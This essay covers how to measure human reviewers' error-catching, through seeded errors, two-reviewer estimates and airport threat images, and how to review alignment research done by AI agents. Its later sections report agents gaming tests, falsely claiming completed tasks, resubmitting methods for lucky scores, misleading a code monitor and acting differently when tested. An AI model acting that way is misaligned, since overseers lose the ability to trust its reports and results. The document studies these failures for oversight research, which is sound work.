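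The laboratory has to count false alarms as well as hits. Gan and Gan (2026) warn in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that seeded errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of flaw someone planted.

If reviewers work with an AI critic, the scores can show whether the critic missed an error or the reviewer dismissed its flag. Suppose the critic flags 15 of 20 seeded errors, and the reviewer accepts 12 of those flags and finds 2 of the other 5 errors unaided. Together they catch 14. The reviewer dismissed the critic's flags for 3 of the 6 missed errors, so clearer evidence for each flag might help more than a critic that finds more errors.

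Some of the tests are worth running with the critic switched off, because a laboratory that tests its reviewers only with the critic running won't know what they could catch if it failed. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors' detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their centres introduced AI-assisted detection. Because the study was observational, lost skill may not be the reason for the fall.

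### What 14 out of 20 means

Suppose the laboratory has improved its reviews and now plants 20 errors over a year. The reviewer catches 14 of them, a hit rate of 70%. Because 20 errors is a small sample, the 95% interval for the hit rate is wide, from about 48% to 85%.

In the same year, the reviewer also catches 14 real flaws in the 200 ordinary analyses, each confirmed by a recheck. If the reviewer catches real flaws as often as planted ones, those 14 are about 70% of the total:

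14 ÷ 0.70 = 20 flaws, so about 6 remain.

If the review caught 85% of real flaws, the top of the interval, the 14 it found would imply a total of about 16 (14 ÷ 0.85), with about 2 missed. If it caught 48%, the bottom of the interval, the total would be about 29 (14 ÷ 0.48), with about 15 missed. This range is slightly too narrow because the number of real flaws caught also varies by chance.

More plants narrow the range, but slowly. In each row of the table the reviewer catches 70% of the plants and 14 real flaws.

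| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval for the hit rate | Real flaws remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 40–89% | 2–21 |
| 20 | 14 | 48–85% | 2–15 |
| 50 | 35 | 56–81% | 3–11 |
| 100 | 70 | 60–78% | 4–9 |

If each planted error takes an hour to prepare and half an hour to review, 20 a year take 30 hours and 100 take 150. For most laboratories, 20 is probably a sensible number, provided nobody reads too much into small changes. Even a rise from 8 of 20 caught one year to 14 of 20 the next could be luck.

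### Estimating from two reviewers

A laboratory can also estimate the number of remaining flaws without planting any, if two people review the same analyses independently. Biologists use the same method to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and then count how many animals in the next catch are marked. According to *Context Engineering* (2026), Eick and colleagues applied the method to software inspections.

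Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and 6 are common to both. The first reviewer found 6 of the second reviewer's 10, which suggests a hit rate of 60%. If the 12 flaws are 60% of the total, the total is 20:

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20.

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about 4 of the estimated 20 remain undetected. This estimate is imprecise too. By the usual approximation, the total could plausibly be as high as 25, which would leave 9. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) says inspections need at least four inspectors to produce suitable estimates.

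A more serious problem is that the formula assumes one reviewer's chance of finding a flaw doesn't depend on whether the other found it. Reviewers who know the same things and read the same files tend to miss the same flaws. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites a finding by Wolfe and colleagues that, in visual searches, a second person tends to miss the same targets as the first.

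Suppose 10 of the laboratory's 20 flaws are obvious, and each reviewer finds 80% of them. The other 10 are subtle, and each reviewer finds 20%. Each will find about 10 flaws, and both will find about 7 of the same ones. The formula gives an estimated total of 10 × 10 ÷ 7, or about 14 flaws. The reviewers found about 13 different flaws, so the laboratory would think they had missed only about one of the seven they actually missed.

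The reviewers in this example never spoke to each other, but the estimate was still wrong because some flaws were harder for both of them to find. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes more elaborate versions of the method that allow some flaws to be harder to find than others. But no version can do much about flaws that every reviewer is certain to miss. If neither reviewer received the sample sheet, for example, a confounded batch will never appear in either list.

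The estimate can also be too high when the two reviewers are given different material, even though this is a good way to catch flaws. If one reads only the code and the other only the sample sheet, they will find few of the same flaws, and the formula gives a higher estimate of how many remain when the overlap is small.

A laboratory that uses an AI critic can treat it as a second reviewer of sorts and compare its confirmed flags with the flaws the human reviewer noted before opening the critique. When both work from the same files, the result is best treated as a minimum.

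### Whether planted errors keep people attentive

Airports use a system called threat image projection, partly in the hope of keeping screeners alert. It adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. If the screener reports the threat, the system reveals that it was fictitious. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

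Planted threat images can show when security screeners' attention slips. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) describes a study in which screeners' hit rate on these images began to fall after ten minutes if the workload was high. A laboratory that plants 20 errors a year has far too few to detect a pattern like that.

The evidence that planting fake threats also improves detection of real ones is weaker. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* mentions research by Catchpole and colleagues, who found higher detection rates at airports that had adopted the system than at those that hadn't. Screeners also told them it made the work more engaging. However, the airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways, and US performance data are not public.

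The same paper reports laboratory experiments in which students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Adding displays with targets planted by the researchers raised the share of real targets that students found from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in another. False alarms stayed rare. But when all the planted targets were of one kind, students got better at finding only that kind. Eye-tracking showed that students looked first at letters resembling the target planted most often, which may explain this.

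If this carries over to data analysis, reviewers in a laboratory that plants only batch problems will become good at spotting batch problems. The students also saw one planted item for every three ordinary displays. At that rate the hypothetical laboratory would need to plant about 67 errors a year, so the 20 it plants to measure the hit rate may do little to improve reviewers' attention.

Chen and Howe compared planting targets with adding a second reader. In one arrangement, two people independently searched each image for a simulated tumour or a letter, and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image and spent the time saved on extra images with planted targets, which raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. Planting produced more hits but also more false alarms, and it did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell images with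 a target from images without one. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial.

People in that experiment seem mainly to have lowered their response criterion. A laboratory could get some of the same effect more easily by telling reviewers how many flaws they miss. No published trial seems to have tested whether planting errors in AI-run analyses keeps reviewers attentive. The closest evidence is the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which people fixed more silent defects after seeing which ones they had missed.

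### Easier flaws and telltale signs

Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport security screeners to rate images of planted threats from their own airport, and the screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The researchers conclude that hit rates on these images probably overstate how often screeners would find real threats.

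A laboratory should likewise treat its measured hit rate as an upper limit. Suppose a reviewer catches 14 real flaws and 70% of planted ones. If the reviewer also catches 70% of real flaws, there were 20 in total and 6 remain. If the reviewer catches only 50% of real flaws, there were 28 and 14 remain. A low score is more trustworthy than a high one, because a reviewer who misses easy flaws is unlikely to catch hard ones. Scores can also be useful for comparing reviewers. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that screeners who do better on planted images also do better on a certification test.

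Scoring each kind of flaw separately removes part of the problem. Suppose the reviewer catches 9 of 10 planted slips and 5 of 10 planted conceptual errors, and also catches 14 real flaws, of which 4 are slips and 10 are conceptual errors. The estimated total of real flaws is 4 ÷ 0.9 + 10 ÷ 0.5, or about 24, so the reviewer missed about 10. Using the overall hit rate of 70% would have given an estimate of 6 missed flaws.

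Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors. An altered file might have a later date than its neighbours, or one line of code might be in a person's style among hundreds in the agent's. A reviewer who notices this will look for signs of tampering instead of checking the science, and may catch the planted errors while missing the real ones. The laboratory can test for this by giving a colleague pairs of altered and unaltered analyses, with a minute for each pair. If the colleague can usually pick the altered one without checking the data, the planted errors need to be better disguised. Using each planted error only once per reviewer also helps.

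### Consent and the Linux dispute

The strongest objection to testing reviewers with planted errors concerns trust. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false identities to send deliberately flawed patches (proposed code changes) to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. They called the patches "hypocrite commits". The following April, after more suspicious patches arrived, the senior developer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned submissions from the university, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*.

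Developers then had to re-examine the University of Minnesota's earlier contributions, which included nearly 400 bug fixes. They found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. The university apologised for the extra work and called the project "inappropriately designed" in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

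The damage was therefore mostly lost trust and wasted time. The maintainers hadn't agreed to take part, and afterwards they had reason to doubt everything the university had sent, including honest fixes. A laboratory head who secretly planted errors could expect similar trouble. Reviewers might start to treat every odd number as a trap, or conclude that nobody thought they were competent.

Airport screeners know that some of the weapons they see are fictitious, but not which ones. Chen and Howe also told their participants about the planted targets, because nobody could deceive professional radiologists in practice, and the plants still changed how people responded. A laboratory can likewise tell its reviewers that it plants errors. Before the first plant, reviewers should agree to the scheme and know roughly how many plants to expect, who will see their scores, and how the laboratory will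 make sure that it removes every planted error.

Announcing the scheme will probably make reviewers more careful than usual at first. Pistillo and colleagues note that both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Spreading the planted errors over the whole year should reduce this effect. Any extra care that remains will make the score too high but will also improve the laboratory's reviews.

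Using the scores to punish people would undo much of the benefit. A reviewer who fears for their job can improve their hit rate by flagging everything, or by asking around about which analyses are real. Reviewers should see each of their results before anyone else does and be able to dispute it, especially as some of the "misses" may be poorly designed planted errors.

### A laboratory with 30 analyses a year

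A laboratory that runs 30 AI analyses a year, 3 of them flawed, can't use the two-reviewer formula, because two people who each find half the flaws will often find none in common, and the formula then divides by zero. It also can't hide 20 planted errors among 30 analyses without completely changing the reviewers' job.

The laboratory can plant five errors a year. If the reviewer misses at least four, something is wrong, because a reviewer who catches 70% of errors would do that badly only about 3% of the time. Catching all five is less informative, since a reviewer who catches only 55% would do so about one time in twenty. Five planted errors a year can show that a review is very poor, but not that it is good. After four years the laboratory will have planted 20, but by then it will probably have changed the AI agent and perhaps the reviewer.

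A quicker option is to have each reviewer work through a test set of 20 old analyses, ten with a planted flaw, over a few afternoons. People who know they are being tested will pay more attention than usual, so the result shows their ability to catch errors rather than their performance in routine reviews. Still, a reviewer who misses most of the conceptual errors under those conditions needs training, or help from a colleague who knows the assay.

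Laboratories that run similar experiments could also exchange altered analyses. Each would get more planted errors for the same work, and its reviewers would be less likely to recognise an old dataset. The laboratories could pool their scores for each kind of flaw, though a pooled hit rate of 70% may combine one laboratory at 90% with another at 50%.

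## Reviewing alignment research done by AI

To test a review by planting errors, you have to know what errors in that kind of work look like. That knowledge is especially hard to get in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. AI agents already do some of this research and may eventually do most of it, with people judging the results. If reviewers approve a wrong conclusion, a company could release a dangerous system believing it is safe.

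### The plan

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe a simplified version of the plan in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Under the plan, today's agents and human researchers look for ways to make the next generation of agents safe, and test whether they have succeeded. They combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys that agent, which then helps with the research on its successor.

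At first, people choose the research directions and write the assessment, while agents run experiments and build tests. Later, agents also propose directions, invent ways of measuring safety and write more of the assessment. People then judge the work much as a funding body judges the results of a grant.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this process could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment even if no agent tries to deceive anyone. They set aside deliberate sabotage by the agents, which is a separate danger.

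### Why a convincing assessment could be wrong

The argument starts from the difficulty of measuring safety directly, since nobody can responsibly give a possibly dangerous agent the chance to do serious harm just to see what it does. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on models they have deliberately made to misbehave. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the real agent.

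Bowkis and colleagues consider that judgement a hard-to-supervise task, meaning one that lacks clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Many tasks without clear criteria are still easy to supervise. Almost everyone can recognise a bus in a picture, though few people could define exactly what makes a picture show one. Scientists' judgement about theories has been less reliable. In the 19th century, for example, physicists widely believed, despite a lack of evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the ether.

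Agents trained on flawed human judgements will learn to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes reviewers notice will become rarer while the ones they overlook remain. Training on human ratings can even make wrong answers more persuasive, as an experiment described earlier found.

Agents may also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model taking it. A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than usual, and a reviewer checking the statistics has little reason to look at file names. More advanced agents might also rely on concepts that people can't understand.

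The final premise is that nobody can safely learn from a mistaken deployment. Physicists believed in the ether for decades and then abandoned it after new experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity, but a developer that wrongly clears a dangerous agent for deployment may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

The evidence for these premises is uneven. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents sometimes present failure as success, but the authors acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Their claim that errors will become harder to catch is a prediction. The last premise is weaker for today's models, because misjudging one of them would probably do less damage.

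### What more attention would fix

Some of these problems come from complacency or haste. Agents can produce research much faster than people can read it, and Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers under pressure to miss more mistakes. More time and the remedies for inattention described earlier should help with that, but they won't help a reviewer who reads carefully and still can't recognise the mistake.

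Suppose 15 of the hypothetical laboratory's 20 flawed analyses a year contain familiar mistakes and 5 contain unfamiliar ones. A careful reviewer catches 80% of the familiar mistakes and 20% of the unfamiliar ones, while a hurried reviewer catches half as many of each. The developer then trains the agent on reviewers' verdicts. Familiar mistakes fall from 15 to 3, but unfamiliar ones stay at 5.

| | Flawed analyses | Missed by a careful reviewer | Missed by a hurried reviewer |
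|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, 200 analyses | 20 | 7 | 13.5 |
| After training, 200 analyses | 8 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| After training, 1,000 analyses | 40 | 23 | 31.5 |

Haste accounts for about half of the hurried reviewer's misses before the training and about a quarter afterwards, so making reviewers more attentive prevents a smaller share of misses once they are trained.

The training is still an improvement if the laboratory runs the same number of analyses, because fewer flaws get through. But the careful reviewer's hit rate has fallen from 65% to about 43%. If the laboratory runs five times as many analyses because its agent is better, more flaws get through than before.

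Reviewers can learn to recognize unfamiliar mistakes. Once someone has spotted the revealing file name, every reviewer can check for it, and people can tell the agents to avoid it. Until then, a test with planted errors won't include it. Arguments that people can't follow are a harder problem, because reviewers can't write a checklist for something they don't understand.

### Five studies with one shared flaw

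An assessment can also be wrong even when reviewers have carefully checked every study in it. Suppose five studies test whether an agent is safe, and each has a 10% chance of clearing an unsafe one. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five clear an unsafe agent is 1 in 100,000 (0.1⁵). But if there is a 5% chance that one shared flaw makes all five wrong, that chance rises to at least 5%, which is at least 5,000 times as high.

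A reviewer who looked at the studies one at a time might see no difference. Each could still be wrong 10% of the time, with about half of that risk coming from the shared flaw. Adding more studies of the same kind hardly helps, because they would have the same flaw.

| Number of studies | All wrong, if errors are independent | All wrong, with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
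| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.0% |

Suppose the developer initially puts the chance that the agent is unsafe at 20%. Suppose also that the studies always clear a safe agent. After five favourable results, the chance that the agent is unsafe is about 1 in 400,000 if the studies' errors are independent, but about 1 in 80 if the developer allows for the possible shared flaw.

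In the same way, five agents could analyse the confounded drug experiment with five different methods and all mistake the reagent kit's effect for the drug's.

Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that all find an agent safe but rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten findings may be wrong. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one AI model also share their training and much of their knowledge. Some links between studies will be unknown, and new ones can appear. For example, if an agent learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable.

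An agent could select a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from safety engineering, where researchers have proposed diagrams that map which pieces of evidence depend on each other.

Adding one different study is probably more useful than adding several similar ones. In the example, a sixth study that didn't share the flaw and had its own 10% error rate would reduce the chance of all the studies being wrong from 5% to 0.5%. The hard part is knowing which assumption the new study needs to avoid.

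### Helping people judge work that is too hard for them

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people evaluate work that they couldn't evaluate well alone. An AI critic is one form of it. In another, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which made the better case. A third approach splits a difficult question into smaller ones that people can check.

Bowkis and colleagues see two problems with applying these methods to safety assessments. First, splitting the question helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and some parts will still require difficult judgements, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a new agent. Second, combining the answers is fairly simple for a logical argument, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on each other. People could judge each of the five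 studies correctly and still multiply their error rates as if they were independent.

Developers could instead train agents on research tasks that people can check, and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. An agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design a better one. But someone who can't judge the new test can't directly confirm that the skill carried over.

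Researchers can study these methods with problems that experts can solve and other people can't. The experts supply the right answers, and the researchers measure how much closer the others get to those answers with AI help. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team uses agents to look for them. This would measure how well people review a body of evidence, whereas the error-planting studies described earlier mostly tested how well they review single pieces of work.

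### The case for treating it like ordinary science

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith is more optimistic about evaluating this research. He divides research into three kinds by how people judge it. In "number go up" research, people check whether a score improved. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether the explanation fits the data and predicts new results. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy, they mostly have to think and argue.

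Carlsmith puts much alignment research in the second group. One of his examples is a study in which language models trained to write insecure code became misaligned more broadly. If a reviewer doubts the explanation, researchers can change the training data and run the experiment again. They can also examine and alter a model's internals much more easily than neuroscientists can study a brain, and many experiments run as fast as the computers allow.

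He also has a more modest goal than judging the work of a superhuman AI. He wants agents that do alignment research as well as the best human experts. If people could trust such agents with experiments, the agents could run huge numbers of them to improve scalable oversight, which might then help people judge the conceptual work.

The comparison with ordinary science is less reassuring about review itself. The *BMJ*'s reviewers, for example, missed most of the planted errors. Science can tolerate this because other researchers repeat experiments and build on them, which exposes some of the mistakes later. Alignment experiments can be checked the same way, and rerunning them is often cheap. But if a mistake leads to an agent being deployed, finding it later may not help, because the decision may not be reversible.

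Carlsmith accepts much of this. He writes that a flawed safety case could do more harm than a failed attempt to make AI more capable, which developers can repeat. He also considers an assessment at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk. He therefore largely agrees with Bowkis and colleagues about which step is hard. They differ more on how much reliable experiments can help with it.

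### Automated researchers on ten known problems

Research at Anthropic has tested the easier part of this plan. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten alignment problems that already had tests, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to retrain a small model. The model was trained with each method for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result.

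The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score).

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would therefore score 0.5. The researchers combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4. If one benchmark showed no improvement, the method scored zero overall.

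The agents found methods that raised the scores on all ten problems. They tried far more methods than people could check by rerunning them, so the researchers relied on other safeguards.

For each problem, the researchers withheld one benchmark from the agents. On all ten of these held-out tests, the agents' top-scoring method beat the original model. The methods chosen for further testing also did better in almost all audits in which another AI invented new situations to provoke bad behaviour. These methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

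Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method. The system froze the paper so the agent couldn't invent a new rationale after seeing the result. One AI monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data, and another checked that the code matched the paper. An agent that changed its code had to get approval again.

A later scan found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the monitor. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and none became a reported method. However, the agents, the code monitor and the final check for cheating all used Claude Opus 4.8. A shortcut that this model doesn't recognise as cheating could have passed every check, so the true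 rate may be higher.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 alignment researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea.

The researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the top one would appear about 8 points better than it was. The methods weren't all equally good, so this exaggerates the problem, but some of the agents' lead is probably luck. The held-out tests are better evidence that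 the methods worked, because they weren't used to choose the agents' top method.

An earlier experiment shows why success on a small model isn't enough. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes agents that looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. The agents recovered 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential, while two human researchers recovered 23%. But when the team tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, they found no statistically significant improvement. This test was limited too, because the team tried only one method and used a simple measure.

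### What people still had to judge

The blog version of the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, contrasts the study with hard-to-supervise research by saying that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". People still had to choose the benchmarks, and the researchers read about 25 test examples and 25 model responses for each one before accepting it. If the questions in an honesty benchmark don't measure honesty, an agent can raise the score without making the model more honest.

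When the agents optimised a single benchmark, their improvements did not generalise. People therefore had to choose several benchmarks that measured the same problem in different ways, and a held-out test different enough to be informative.

They also had to decide how much damage to a model's other abilities was acceptable. The automatic check rejected a method only if it caused a clear drop in knowledge, mathematics or instruction following. With the reported methods, instruction-following scores fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. All ten passed because the tests were too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that the model's abilities are unchanged.

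Relying on benchmarks makes reviewing more manageable, because a few dozen benchmarks are easier to examine properly than 1,601 methods. But a mistake in a benchmark affects every method it scores, so the benchmarks deserve more time than any single result.

A laboratory could borrow some of these safeguards, such as freezing the agent's description of its method before it sees any results. The laboratory would still have to choose held-out data that didn't share a flaw with the original data, such as the reagent kit problem.

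Problems that nobody has thought of have no benchmark. The researchers list this as a limit of their approach and say that the results may not generalise to research that is hard to supervise. They showed that agents can make progress once people have chosen a good measure, but they didn't test whether people can choose one for a more advanced agent or combine many such results into a sound safety assessment.

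### Who reviews the work

In its 2026 statements, Anthropic described AI doing more of the checking while people keep the final judgement. In April, it wrote that automated researchers need evaluations they can't tamper with, and that people must inspect both their results and methods. It expected evaluating research to become a bigger bottleneck than thinking of ideas, and warned that the agents' ideas might eventually become an "alien science" that people find hard to verify.

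Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how the company reviews its code, more than 80% of which Claude now writes. An automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change before it joins the main codebase. A test on past changes found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for its human reviewers. It says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and Bowkis and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to make reviewers miss more. People at the company still choose which problems to work on and which results to trust.

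Outsiders have also reviewed some of the company's conclusions. In May, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the risks of AI speeding up AI research. The section drew partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. The faults METR found were mostly in the step from evidence to a conclusion about risk, which is the step Bowkis and colleagues worry about most.
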